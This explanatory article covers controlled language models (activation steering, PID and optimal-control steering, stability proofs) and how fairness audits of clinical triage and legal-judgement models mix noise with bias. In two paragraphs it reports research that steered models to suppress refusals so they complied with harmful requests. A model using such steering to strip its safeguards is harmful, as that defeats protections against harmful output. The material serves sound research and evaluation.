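# Fairness and accountability when controlled language models are used in medicine and law

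## What a controlled language model is and what control makes stable

A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that takes in text and continues it. A controlled language model has an added mechanism that keeps its behaviour near a chosen target. The mechanism may act on the numbers inside the model, on how the model picks its next word, or on whether it answers at all. Developers add such mechanisms because a language model's behaviour is hard to predict without them. The same model can produce polite text for weeks and then an insult, or give two different answers to the same question within a minute.

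In medicine and law, people act on a language model's answers. A doctor in an emergency department might describe a 58-year-old woman with two hours of chest tightness and nausea and a normal first heart tracing, and ask whether she needs more cardiac tests tonight or can go home. The doctor relies on the reply, and so does the patient, who may never see it. A lawyer might ask who should win when a company claims that a state's restriction on its advertising violates free speech. The lawyer then uses the reply to advise the client to sue or to drop the matter. If a judge's clerk asks the same question, both parties depend on the reply.

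People in that position can reasonably want fairness and accountability as well as predictability. Fairness is the absence of unjustified differences in treatment or error between people or groups. Bias is a systematic difference in answers tied to a personal characteristic that should not matter to the question, as when a system recommends cardiac tests for an insured patient but not for an uninsured one with the same symptoms. Accountability means that an identifiable party has to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Whether control helps with any of these depends on what the controller holds steady.

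Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, cite a 2024 study that found hallucinations (invented or false content) at rates of 17 to 33% in legal research tools, even in products that vendors had advertised as free of them. They also cite studies of clinical documentation that classed about 44% of medical models' hallucinations as major, the kind that can injure a patient. The legal figures describe products of 2024 and are no guide to the error rates of current ones. To reduce such errors, Amo Alonso and Pavone propose controlling models as engineers control aircraft and chemical plants, by measuring a few relevant quantities while the system runs and correcting them when they drift. They informally define controllable AI as a system that dependably behaves in the ways its specification allows and avoids unwanted behaviour. People still have to write that specification, and a controller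 pushes the model towards whatever target it is given, whether or not the target is a good one.

### From a question to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Activations are the numbers that the model computes internally, layer by layer, while it processes text. After the last layer the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

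p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T), with the sum running over all tokens j

T is the temperature, a setting that the user or developer chooses. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with scores 2 and 1. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. At temperature 0.5, they are 88% and 12%, and as the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the higher-scoring token approaches 100%. At a temperature of exactly 0, the software picks the top token every time. At any higher temperature it samples, drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities. It then adds the token to the text and runs the model again to get the next one, so a single different draw early in a reply can change everything that follows.

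Amo Alonso and Pavone describe a language model's operation as nested processes, each with its own axis. Along the depth axis, activations pass from layer to layer. Along the generation axis, the model adds one token after another, drawing each at random. The other two axes are the positions within the text and the exchanges with the user. A controller that acts between layers can change the probability of each token, but the model still draws the token at random.

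### Ways of controlling an answer

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, sorts the methods for controlling a model into optimising its input, editing its parameters and intervening on its activations. The last of these, called steering, changes activations while the model runs in order to change its behaviour without retraining. Steering has a substantive target, such as "less toxic" or "more truthful".

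Fixed decoding is meant only to produce the same text every time. The operator sets the temperature to 0 and, where the software allows it, also fixes the seed, the number from which the random draws start.

Majority voting leaves each run random but makes the final answer steadier. The system asks the model the same question many times and returns the most common answer. If a single run favours the advertiser with probability 0.7, a vote over 5 runs favours the advertiser about 84% of the time, and a vote over 21 runs about 97% of the time. Unless the system reports the split, the user can't see that three runs in ten went the other way. A lawyer deciding whether to settle may find that split more useful than the majority answer.

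Abstention is a system's refusal to answer when its estimated confidence is too low. It changes which questions the system answers but not the content of its answers.

### Feedback steering, step by step

Steering has the most developed theory of the four, and it is the one for which researchers offer proofs of stability. The procedure begins with two sets of example prompts. One set shows the behaviour that the developer wants to leave behind (toxic text, say) and the other shows the target behaviour. The developer runs both sets through the model, records the activations at every layer k, and takes the average of each set. The error at layer k is the difference between the averages:

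r(k) = average target activation at layer k − average current activation at layer k

The vector r(k) is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of the activations, so it has a direction as well as a size. The simplest kind of steering adds a multiple of r(k) to the model's activations at layer k. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) shows that several popular steering methods amount to this, and that it is a form of what engineers call proportional control, in which the correction is proportional to the current error.

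Proportional controllers have a known defect. Think of a car whose cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to the missing speed. On a long hill the car settles somewhat below the set speed. At exactly the set speed the error would be zero, the extra throttle would be zero too, and the hill would slow the car again. Nguyen and colleagues prove a matching result for steering: as long as some persistent disturbance acts on the activations, a proportional controller leaves a residual error that does not go away. Their method, PID Steering, adds the two terms that control engineers have used against this for a century:

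u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + r(1) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k−1)]

Here u(k) is the push at layer k, and K_p, K_i and K_d are fixed strengths that the developer tunes. The proportional term responds to the current error. The integral term adds up the errors of all earlier layers, so a small error that persists produces a growing push. The derivative term responds to the change in error since the last layer. When the error shrinks quickly, this term reduces the push, which keeps the activations from overshooting the target.

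An example with invented numbers, for a single direction, shows what each term contributes. Let the errors at layers 0 to 3 be 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.5, with K_p = 0.5, K_i = 0.1 and K_d = 0.05. At layer 1 the proportional, integral and derivative terms are 1.0, 0.4 and −0.1, so the push is 1.3. At layer 3 they are 0.75, 0.75 and 0, so the push is 1.5. The push is larger than at layer 1 even though the error is smaller, because the integral term has accumulated the errors from earlier layers.

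The integral term cancels only the part of a disturbance that lies in directions a push can influence from one layer to the next. Nguyen and colleagues state in their theorem that the rest remains.

The main experiment with PID Steering tested toxic language. Two small open models continued 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection for such tests, and the results are averages over ten runs. An automatic classifier rated 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's continuations as toxic without steering and 0.51% with PID Steering. For Llama3-8B, the share fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, dropped slightly with steering, from 53.1 to 51.3 for Gemma2-2B and from 65.3 to 64.5 for Llama3-8B.

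Most of these large reductions come from steering itself. The corresponding method with only the proportional term had already brought toxicity down to 0.68% and 1.21%, and the additional gain from the integral and derivative terms is modest given the reported spreads of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points around all these figures. Measured toxicity also depends on what does the rating. A second language model rated 13.42% and 15.00% of the same unsteered systems' continuations toxic, about three times the classifier's figures. It still rated 2.90% and 4.36% toxic after steering, so the near-zero results partly reflect the choice of classifier.

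Nguyen and colleagues also used the controller in the other direction, to suppress refusals so that models would comply with harmful requests. On Llama3.1-8B, the attack succeeded in 94.85% of cases. In their ethics statement, they foresee no negative impact from the work, but concede that tighter control over activations may make it easier to generate harmful content such as "persuasive misinformation or biased narratives". They call for safeguards, transparency, accountability and continuing ethical review. Biased narratives are especially relevant to hospitals and courts, because a developer who builds the target set from slanted examples gets a model that keeps the slant, even though the error as the controller defines it is small.

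#### What optimal control adds

In PID Steering, the developer computes the errors r(k) in advance as averages over training prompts. When a doctor asks a question, the model receives pushes that fit the average training prompt, and nobody measures the activations that question produces. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) point this out in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* and call the result effectively open-loop, meaning control without live feedback.

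Their alternative, Activation-LQR, measures the live activation z(k) at each layer. It takes the unit vector v(k) that points from the unwanted behaviour to the wanted one, computes how far the activation extends along it, and compares that with a target strength b(k):

u(k) = [b(k) − v(k)·z(k)] · G(k) v(k)

If the activation already has the target strength, the bracket is zero and the controller does nothing. To compute the matrix G(k), Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by a linear map, which lets them predict how a push at one layer affects the next. They then solve a classical problem, choosing the pushes at all layers to minimise the squared distance from the target plus a penalty on the size of the pushes. They solve it once, in advance, and reuse the solution for every prompt, which is justified only if the linear maps for different prompts are similar. In Gemma-2-2B, they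 found a similarity of around 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the early and late layers, and less in the middle ones.

Skifstad and colleagues also reran the toxicity test with PID Steering among the rival methods. The figures are the percentages of continuations that a classifier rated toxic.

| Model | No steering | PID Steering | Activation-LQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
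| Llama-3-8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.12 |

PID Steering gave no improvement on the Qwen model. A rival team ran and tuned it, so the result calls for some caution. Still, a theorem about shrinking errors evidently does not ensure that a method that works on one model will work on another.

Activation-LQR also has drawbacks, which are clearest in the test of truthfulness. On questions that invite common misconceptions, steering raised a combined score for true and informative answers from 53.17 to 76.28 on Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55.29 to 84.70 on Qwen-2.5-32B. It also lowered the MMLU score by about seven points on both models. Anyone steering a medical assistant towards truthfulness would need to know which knowledge it had lost.

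Using the basic steering method to suppress refusals in Gemma-2-9B eliminated them on 104 harmful prompts, but only about 14% of the replies did what the prompt asked. The rest neither refused nor complied. A variant that acts on all token positions raised the figure to 77%. The basic method had acted on the internal direction it was given, but the compliance people would have expected mostly did not follow. Steering always acts on a stand-in for the behaviour, a direction in the activations that somebody has matched to a word like "refusal" or "toxicity".

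### Three properties that go by the name of stability

"Stability" means different things in papers on controlled models and papers on their answers. In control theory, it means that a system has bounded internal states, with activations that stay within a known distance of a target. The proofs concern these activations, but doctors and lawyers care about the answers. Run-to-run stability is how often a system gives the same answer when asked the identical question again. Stability under rewording is how often the answer stays the same when the question is reworded without changing its meaning.

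A good example of such a proof comes from Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, a team that overlaps in part with the one behind PID Steering. ControlJEPA is a training method. It adds a penalty while the developer fine-tunes the model, and the penalty is inactive when the model answers questions. The idea is to draw a straight line from the activations at the start of a stretch of text to those at its end, and to measure how far the activations in between stray sideways. Let V(t) be the squared sideways distance at token t, divided by the squared length of the line. Training penalises every violation of the condition

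V(t+1) ≤ γ · V(t) + τ, where γ lies between 0 and 1 and τ is a small allowance

V starts at zero, so if the condition holds at every step, V can grow to at most τ + γτ + γ²τ + … = τ/(1 − γ), and the activations stay inside a tube around the line. For example, with γ = 0.95 and an allowance of τ = 0.01, V can reach at most 0.2, so the activations may deviate sideways by up to 45% of the line's length.

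The method raised accuracy by about ten percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning, both on a set of mathematics problems and on a set of factual questions. In practice, the condition does not hold at every step, and the developers do not want it to. Accuracy was 86.78% with γ at 0.95 but fell to 28.7% when they tightened it to 0.8, because a very narrow tube leaves the model too little room to represent different meanings.

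The guarantees proved in the ControlJEPA paper apply to the paths that activations take during training. They do not formally extend to new inputs, although the smoother paths persisted in experiments. Nguyen and colleagues write that the method "does not directly address alignment, fairness, privacy, factuality" or several other concerns, and that the guarantees apply to the geometry of hidden states (activations) "rather than to safe or truthful model behavior". If a vendor's claim that a medical or legal product is "provably stable" rests on this type of proof, it should not be taken to mean that the product is fair, safe or truthful.

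It helps to see why the gap exists, because no amount of extra rigour in the same kind of proof would close it. Suppose that the activations at the last layer stay within a distance d of some target point c, and that the answer turns on whether the model produces token A ("discharge") or token B ("test"). The model computes each score by multiplying the activations with a fixed vector, a for token A and b for token B. At the target point, A leads by (a − b)·c. Within distance d, that lead can change by as much as d times the length of a − b. So even at temperature 0 the bound fixes the answer only if

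(a − b)·c > d · ‖a − b‖

Stability theorems limit d but not the size of the lead. In a hard case, where good arguments point both ways, we should expect a small lead, so the answer can flip even when the bound holds.

Even if the activations were identical on every run, which no theorem guarantees, a model sampled at a temperature above 0 could still give different answers. If the probabilities are 70% for a decision favoring one party and 30% for the other, two independent runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%.

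Some controllers add randomness of their own. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) built a controller that decides at random whether to steer at each token, with a probability based on how far the recent text has fallen short of the target. They prove that the loop is stable for a linear approximation of the model's response, meaning that the average error settles down and the variance of the error stays below a limit. They describe the result as "not a worst-case guarantee" for the full process. Even with limited variance, the reply can differ on every run.

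A reworded question starts from different activations, so an error bound has to cover the new starting point. The bound for Activation-LQR does this by adding the initial deviation to the accumulated errors of the linear approximation. The bound shrinks from layer to layer only if the controlled system contracts fast enough. Even then, it only limits the distance from a target strength along one direction, such as toxicity, and the choice between "discharge" and "test" may depend on other directions.

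Repeatable output does not imply that a model is controlled, either. A model that runs on one machine with fixed decoding can return the same text every time without a controller or any bound on its activations.

### How often the same question gets a different answer

The demand for run-to-run stability is reasonable, and law shows why most clearly. The Supreme Court of Virginia permanently removed a judge, James Shull, who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) use his case as a comparison and ask how much a language model's legal judgement depends on chance.

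Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected 500 US federal appeals court decisions in which the judges had split, so that a judge had written in favour of each side. A language model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of the best arguments for each party. It also changed the names, since the original decisions were almost certainly in the tested models' training data. The researchers then asked three leading models 20 times which party should prevail in each case, using identical text and a temperature of 0. They counted a model as unstable on a case if any of its 20 answers differed from the rest. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the cases, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

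All three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so the pattern matters more than the exact percentages. The models were mostly unstable on different questions. All three were unstable on only 24 of the 500, and the correlations between models were weak, at 0.12 to 0.18, so difficulty alone rarely explained the instability. A legal expert who read pairs of contradictory answers found no unsound analysis; the answers gave different weight to the same considerations. One question on which all three models were unstable concerned free speech in commerce, much like the advertising case above. It depended on whether a restriction went further than the state's interest required, and each model's answer to that changed between runs.

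Greater stability did not bring greater accuracy. Claude 3.5, by far the most stable of the three models, agreed with the actual court in 52.89% of runs, while GPT-4o, which was unstable on four times as many questions, agreed in 53.88%. Agreement near 50% is understandable because the cases had split the judges themselves, but Claude 3.5's consistency was not a sign that it had found the right answer.

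#### Why temperature 0 is not enough

At temperature 0 the program always takes the top token, so the same question should produce the same text. The text can still differ because of computer arithmetic and the way companies serve their models. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the first two numbers are added first, and 0.6 if the last two are. A language model adds a huge number of rounded values for every token. If the top two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last decimal place can swap their order, and the two replies diverge from that token on.

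In a hosted service, the order of addition can vary for many reasons. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme think the likely causes are that successive calls may go to servers with slightly different hardware, and that a service may split one call between several processors whose load keeps changing. They add that nobody outside the companies can be sure, since the systems are proprietary. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, reports other possible causes from earlier research, including the batching of requests from different users, faulty sampling code and hardware bugs. According to the same research, a local installation can reproduce its output if the operator fixes the seed, the batch size and the decoding settings, while hosted services often add variation through optimisations that the customer cannot see. A hospital that rents a hosted model therefore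 cannot make its output stable from run to run by choosing a setting, and has to either measure the variation or run the model itself.

Nicholson's own experiment is small, but it tests both identical and reworded prompts on the same models. Nicholson ran everyday prompts, such as a request for advice on starting a vegetable garden, 20 or 30 times each on a hosted model, gpt-4o-mini, and a local one, llama3.1-8b, then divided the number of different texts by the number of runs. At temperature 0 with identical prompts, this ratio was 0.24 for the hosted model and 0.09 for the local one, or about seven and three different texts in 30 runs. (Perfect repetition would give one text in 30, or 0.03.) When Nicholson replaced some words with synonyms or rephrased the prompt, the ratios rose to 0.57 and 0.27. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text, whether or not the prompt was reworded.

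The measure counts every change of wording, so it treats a harmless paraphrase the same as a reversed recommendation, and even a sensible model might answer a rephrased question in slightly different words. The figures therefore don't measure how often advice would change, but they show that a system can be fairly repeatable on identical text and much less so on equivalent text. Patients and clients phrase the same question in different ways, so a test that repeats one fixed prompt will make a system look more consistent than its users find it.

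Any assessment still has to start by running the model repeatedly on identical text. The instability floor is the share of these runs in which the answer changes. Without it, a tester who changes only the patient's insurance status and gets a different recommendation can't tell whether the insurance caused the change or the answer would have changed anyway.

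## Why a stable answer can still be unfair

Suppose a hospital reduces its model's instability floor to zero, so that an identical question always gets the same answer. If the model recommends cardiac tests for an insured patient with chest tightness and sends an uninsured patient with the same symptoms home, it now does so every time. A system can do well on run-to-run stability and badly on fairness, or the reverse, because stability compares its answers about one patient, while fairness concerns how it treats different patients.

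### Three measures of fairness that can disagree

In a counterfactual test, the system receives the same question twice with only a personal detail changed, such as race, sex or insurance. It passes if its answer stays the same or, where answers are partly random, if the probability of each answer stays the same. Equal treatment rates, also called demographic parity, require the system to recommend treatment for the same share of each group. Equal error rates require that, in each group, the system miss the same share of patients who need treatment and recommend it for the same share of those who don't need it.

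An invented example shows how these can differ. A hundred insured and a hundred uninsured patients arrive at a hospital with chest pain. Cardiac tests are needed by 20 of the insured patients and 40 of the uninsured, because people without insurance tend to wait until they are sicker. The hospital could use any of three rules. The first is idealised and tests exactly the patients in need. The second tests the 30 most urgent patients in each group. The third tests everyone whose file mentions a warning sign, such as earlier heart trouble. Uninsured patients have seen fewer doctors, so their files contain less, and this rule catches 18 of the 20 insured patients in need but only 20 of the 40 uninsured ones. It also tests 8 insured and 6 uninsured patients who don't need it.

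| Rule | Does changing only the insurance status change any answer? | Tested (insured / uninsured) | In need but missed (insured / uninsured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly those in need | No | 20% / 40% | 0% / 0% |
| The 30 most urgent in each group | Yes | 30% / 30% | 0% / 25% |
| Anyone with a warning sign on file | No | 26% / 26% | 10% / 50% |

All three rules are perfectly stable. The rule that identifies exactly the patients who need help has unequal treatment rates, but few people would object to that. The warning-sign rule passes the counterfactual test and has equal treatment rates, but it misses half of the uninsured patients who need help.

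Many systems give a risk score instead of a yes or no. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves that no such score can meet three fairness conditions at once unless it predicts perfectly or the two groups have the same share of people in need. The first condition is that the score is calibrated in each group, so that of the people with a score of 60%, 60% are in need. The second is that people in need have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who are not in need do too.

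In the hospital above, suppose that the score takes only the values 60% and 10% and is calibrated in both groups. Then 20 insured and 60 uninsured patients must have the high score, because no other split gives the right totals. Among patients in need, the average score is 40% for the insured and 55% for the uninsured. Among those not in need, it is 15% and 30%. A given score means the same thing in both groups, yet uninsured patients who are not in need have on average twice the score of insured ones. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, involved the same conflict. Its critics pointed to unequal errors for Black and white defendants, and its defenders replied that the scores were equally well calibrated for both. Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend a way to settle such conflicts, so whoever writes the specification for a controlled language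 model has to choose which measure of fairness to put first.

The counterfactual test that auditors run is also weaker than the idea it is named after. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) counts a decision as fair to a person if its probability would be the same had that person belonged to another group, including any changes this would have made to their life. In one example, a car insurer charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers like them. If members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, they pay more because of their race, even though the insurer never considers race.

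The warning-sign rule has the same flaw. Its output doesn't change when an auditor replaces "uninsured" with "insured", because the rule doesn't read that word. But the patient would have had a thicker file with insurance. To test for this, the auditor needs a causal model of how insurance affects files, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that such models rest on strong assumptions. Researchers also disagree on how the causal definition relates to simpler measures. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt, 2022) argues that any system that satisfies the causal definition must have equal treatment rates. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) is a later reply. The audits of language models below all use the simpler test, which changes or adds words in the text.

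### Why neither property implies the other

Let P(x) be the probability that a system recommends tests when it reads case x. The system is perfectly stable if P(x) is 0 or 1 for every case. It passes the counterfactual test if P(x) = P(x′), where x′ is the same case with the personal detail changed. A perfectly stable system can fail this test because P(x) can be 1 while P(x′) is 0. For example, a system that recommends tests for all insured patients and no uninsured ones is perfectly stable, but it fails the test on every case when the detail changed is insurance status.

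A system can also meet fairness criteria without being stable. A system that tosses a fair coin for every patient has P(x) = P(x′) = 0.5. It passes the counterfactual test, and its treatment rates and error rates are equal across groups. Even the causal definition of Kusner and colleagues allows it, because that definition concerns the distribution of predictions. Yet when a question is repeated, the system gives a different answer half the time. Very few people would want this in a hospital, which is a reason to require accuracy and stability as well as fairness, and not to assume that any one of them ensures the others.

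### What a flip rate consists of

Most audits report the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the answer changes in a counterfactual test. This figure mixes bias with noise. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) shows exactly how the two mix for a yes-or-no action.

Take one case and let p be the probability that the system recommends tests for the insured version, and q the probability for the uninsured version. The tester asks once about each. The answers differ if the insured patient gets the tests and the uninsured one doesn't, or the other way round:

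expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

If the tester instead asks about the insured version twice, the answers differ with probability 2p(1 − p). That is the instability floor for the insured version, and 2q(1 − q) is the floor for the uninsured one. Their average is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this average from the expected flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². So

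expected flip rate = average of the two floors + (p − q)²

With p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, each floor is 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.495. Adding the squared difference of 0.01 gives an expected flip rate of 0.505. An uninsured patient is ten percentage points less likely to get the tests, but this raises the flip rate by only one percentage point. A tester who sees 50.5% beside a floor of 49.5% could easily attribute the difference to chance.

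The direction of the flips is more informative. In 1,000 such pairs, about 303 flips favour the insured patient and about 202 favour the uninsured one, whereas without bias they would split evenly. Counting directions can also miss bias, because a bias against the uninsured in some cases can cancel out a bias in their favour in others.

Testers need to measure the noise floor on both versions. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.8, the expected flip rate is 0.44, but the floor for the p version alone is 0.48. A tester who measured only that floor would conclude that the system changes its answer less often than noise alone would cause, even though the two probabilities differ by 20 percentage points.

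### What stabilising does to a difference

Suppose the hospital now tries to make the model's answers more stable by running it five times for each patient and taking the majority answer. An insured patient's probability of getting the tests rises from 0.55 to 0.593, while an uninsured patient's falls from 0.45 to 0.407. The gap between them grows from 0.10 to about 0.19. As the number of runs increases, the system approaches one that always takes the more likely action. That system is perfectly consistent, but it tests every insured patient with these symptoms and no uninsured ones, so the gap is 1.

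When the action is rare, the same steps make the gap smaller. If the probabilities of being tested are 0.10 and 0.05, a majority vote over five runs reduces them to about 0.009 and 0.001. A system that always takes the more likely action tests nobody, so the gap disappears.

| Probability in a single run (insured / uninsured) | Gap, single run | Gap, vote over 5 runs | Gap, always the likelier action |
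|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 / 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 1 |
| 0.10 / 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.007 | 0 |
| 0.90 / 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 |

The last row is the most worrying for an audit. The model is thirty points less likely to recommend the tests for an uninsured patient, but after full stabilisation both patients get them, so the counterfactual test finds no difference. The answers are equal in this case, but the bias is still in the model. If the next case has slightly milder symptoms that lower both probabilities by 0.2, to 0.70 and 0.40, only the insured patient gets the tests, and the gap jumps from 0 to 1.

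Stabilising can therefore enlarge, shrink or hide a difference, depending on where the probabilities lie. A vote over five runs widens the gap if both probabilities are between about 0.24 and 0.76, and narrows it if both are below or both above that range. Stability therefore does not guarantee fairness. How often stabilising makes a real system less fair is an empirical question that depends on how many cases have probabilities near the middle.

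### Floors measured in a clinical system

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how large the noise is in practice, using 16 synthetic patient cases. In each case, a language model went through an emergency visit in stages. It set the urgency, ordered tests, received fixed results, decided on admission and intensive care, prescribed drugs and wrote the documentation. The researchers recorded six yes-or-no actions per case. They ran each case ten times with nothing changed and compared every pair of runs, which gives 45 comparisons per case and action.

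Their main model, which the software reported as Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its action in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for advising caution, so some of that disagreement may come from a vague question. Six models from five vendors had noise floors from 2.5% to 23.7%. The lowest and highest floors came from two small models of nearly the same size, so a buyer could not have guessed the floor from the size. Other audits have begun to account for this. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites these floors and compares its own estimates with a noise floor measured on the models it tested. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) estimated a floor by running 500 emergency cases twice at temperature 0.

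A small pilot in the same study shows how an auditor without a floor could mistake ordinary variation between runs for a demographic effect. On four cases with six actions each, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes) changed 6 of the 24 actions, while repeating the original description word for word, which gives the floor, changed 5. Bellibatlu and colleagues later found that one prompt in the reference runs had extra wording, which spoils part of the comparison, and they claim no demographic effect from the pilot.

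The main model made the same choice in all ten runs for 75 of the 96 combinations of case and action. In 11 of the other 21, the observed rate was between 0.3 and 0.7, which is within the range where voting over five runs widens a gap. If such a model has a demographic lean in those decisions, voting would probably strengthen it.

Voting over five runs reduced the main model's noise floor by 39% (confidence interval 18 to 64%). Setting the temperature to 0 reduced noise more, bringing the floor to zero for three of four locally run models and from 23.8% to 2.7% for the fourth. A hosted model still disagreed with itself in about 2% of comparisons at that setting.

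These measurements are weak evidence about other hospitals' systems. The study used only sixteen synthetic cases, and the intervals for single actions are wide. The researchers could neither set nor record the sampling settings of the two hosted models of the six, so those settings may explain part of the spread between models. They also measured floors only for the reference description. The study does show that a clinical model's answers can contradict each other often enough to mask a modest demographic effect.

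### Models that repeat themselves perfectly and still react

A model that always gives the same answer to the same case can still react to the wrong things. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on the triage of children in emergency departments. The models assigned each child one of five levels of urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale that most US emergency departments use. The researchers first ran 352 cases five times with fixed decoding. Seven of the ten models gave identical answers throughout. One was consistent on only 3.72% of cases, and the researchers dropped it.

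The researchers then added a single line to each case, such as the child's race, the family's insurance or the need for an interpreter, and compared the result with the model's answer to the case without the line. They instructed the models to ignore such details. The seven perfectly repeatable models assigned the same level as before in 95, 89, 81, 77, 60, 47 and 28% of the cases with an added line about race or language. MedGemma-27B-Text-IT, a model built for medicine, had the lowest figure, and it moved the child by two levels or more in response to more than half of the added lines.

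The 28% figure needs some caution. The paper also gives a pooled rate of change for all 39 lines, and only two models exceed 27% there, neither of them MedGemma-27B-Text-IT. But that model changed its answer for about 71% of the demographic and socioeconomic insertions, which cover 15 of the 39 lines. Those changes alone should put its pooled rate above 27%, so the two results conflict unless the pooled table counts cases differently. The argument doesn't depend on this model, because MedGemma-27B-IT was just as repeatable and changed its answer about 40% of the time in both tables.

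#### A reaction to any added line

A larger problem with reading these numbers as bias is that the original question had no added line, so a model may have reacted to the presence of a line rather than its content. For two of the models, the researchers report results for each line separately. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model, changed its triage level in 19.03% of cases when the added line stated only that the patient spoke English. Prejudice against English speakers is a very unlikely explanation, so a large part of this model's "demographic" sensitivity is sensitivity to added text.

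The informative comparison is between two versions of the file that both include a line about language. With the English line, the base model rated 4.83% of the children (17 of 352) as more urgent than before. With the line about needing an interpreter, it rated 17.05% (60) as more urgent. So at least 43 children had a different triage level depending on which line the file included. Some clinicians might defend the model's greater caution with families who needed an interpreter. But the prompt had ruled out such a difference, and the model gave the same answers on all five runs.

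In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a different kind of test. They swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of them. When they instead kept the gender and reworded one sentence, the answer changed in 14.1%, which was not statistically distinguishable from the first rate.

This doesn't rule out gender bias in the model. The identity above implies that a small bias barely changes the flip rate, and Yang and colleagues add that a shift in probability from 0.95 to 0.85 doesn't change the chosen answer. They recommend comparing probabilities with those from a rewording that changes a similar amount of text. With that method, they found a clear gender bias in another task, guessing people's occupations from short biographies.

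Reordering the answer options can change a model's answers more than rerunning the test does. *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (2026) tested models on BBQ, a standard set of questions about social stereotypes. Rerunning the audit with a different random seed changed 0.52% of 1.19 million decisions, but for some models, swapping the order of the options changed 38 to 73% of answers.

#### What fine-tuning changed

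Aljohani and colleagues also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B on about 117,000 triage cases with urgency levels assigned by nurses. Each version, base and fine-tuned, gave identical answers over five runs. In the insertion test, however, the pooled rate of change was 16.02% for the base version and 5.27% for the fine-tuned one. With the fine-tuned version, the English line and the interpreter line each led to a more urgent rating for 6 of the 352 children. A buyer who compared the two versions on run-to-run stability would have missed the difference in the insertion test.

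A model could achieve a low rate of change by ignoring everything added to a case. To rule this out, the researchers added findings that should change the triage level. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency in every case when the added line reported an active seizure, and in 89.77% of cases when it reported severe pain that nothing relieved. The base model did so in 85.80% and 63.92% of cases, respectively. The fine-tuned model therefore responded more to relevant clinical facts, and less to irrelevant ones, than the base model did.

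Some differences remained. The fine-tuned model lowered the urgency in 5.11% of cases when the file placed the family in a well-off neighbourhood and in 1.13% when it placed them in a deprived one. A line about an overnight or weekend rush led it to lower the urgency in 10.51% of cases, although a rush doesn't affect how ill a child is.

Insertion tests also cannot detect some biases that a model learns from its training labels. The labels came from nurses, and earlier studies of human triage had found differences by race, language and insurance. If nurses underrate complaints that are more common in one group, a model can learn to do the same from the complaints alone. Like the warning-sign rule, it would then ignore the added line but still make unequal errors across groups.

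#### Equal flip rates, different causes

Outside medicine, *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade call-centre staff. Such grades can affect pay and promotion. The models read transcripts of 3,000 real calls and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the employee had greeted the customer. The researchers changed the employee's name, religion or tone, or added notes on past performance, and counted how often the answers changed.

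Claude 3.5 Haiku had a baseline of 0.00%, meaning that it reversed no judgements when the researchers made none of their changes. With the changes, its average flip rate was 10.57%. DeepSeek-R1 had a baseline of 9.00% and a similar flip rate of 10.88%. Noise could account for most of DeepSeek-R1's flip rate but none of Claude 3.5 Haiku's, so the more stable model is the one that demonstrably reacted to the changes. Not all of the 13 kinds of change were demographic, and some of the strongest effects came from earlier coaching notes. The 10.57% therefore does not measure prejudice alone, but it does measure reactions to details that should not affect a judgement about whether an employee said hello.

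### Whether fairness requires stability

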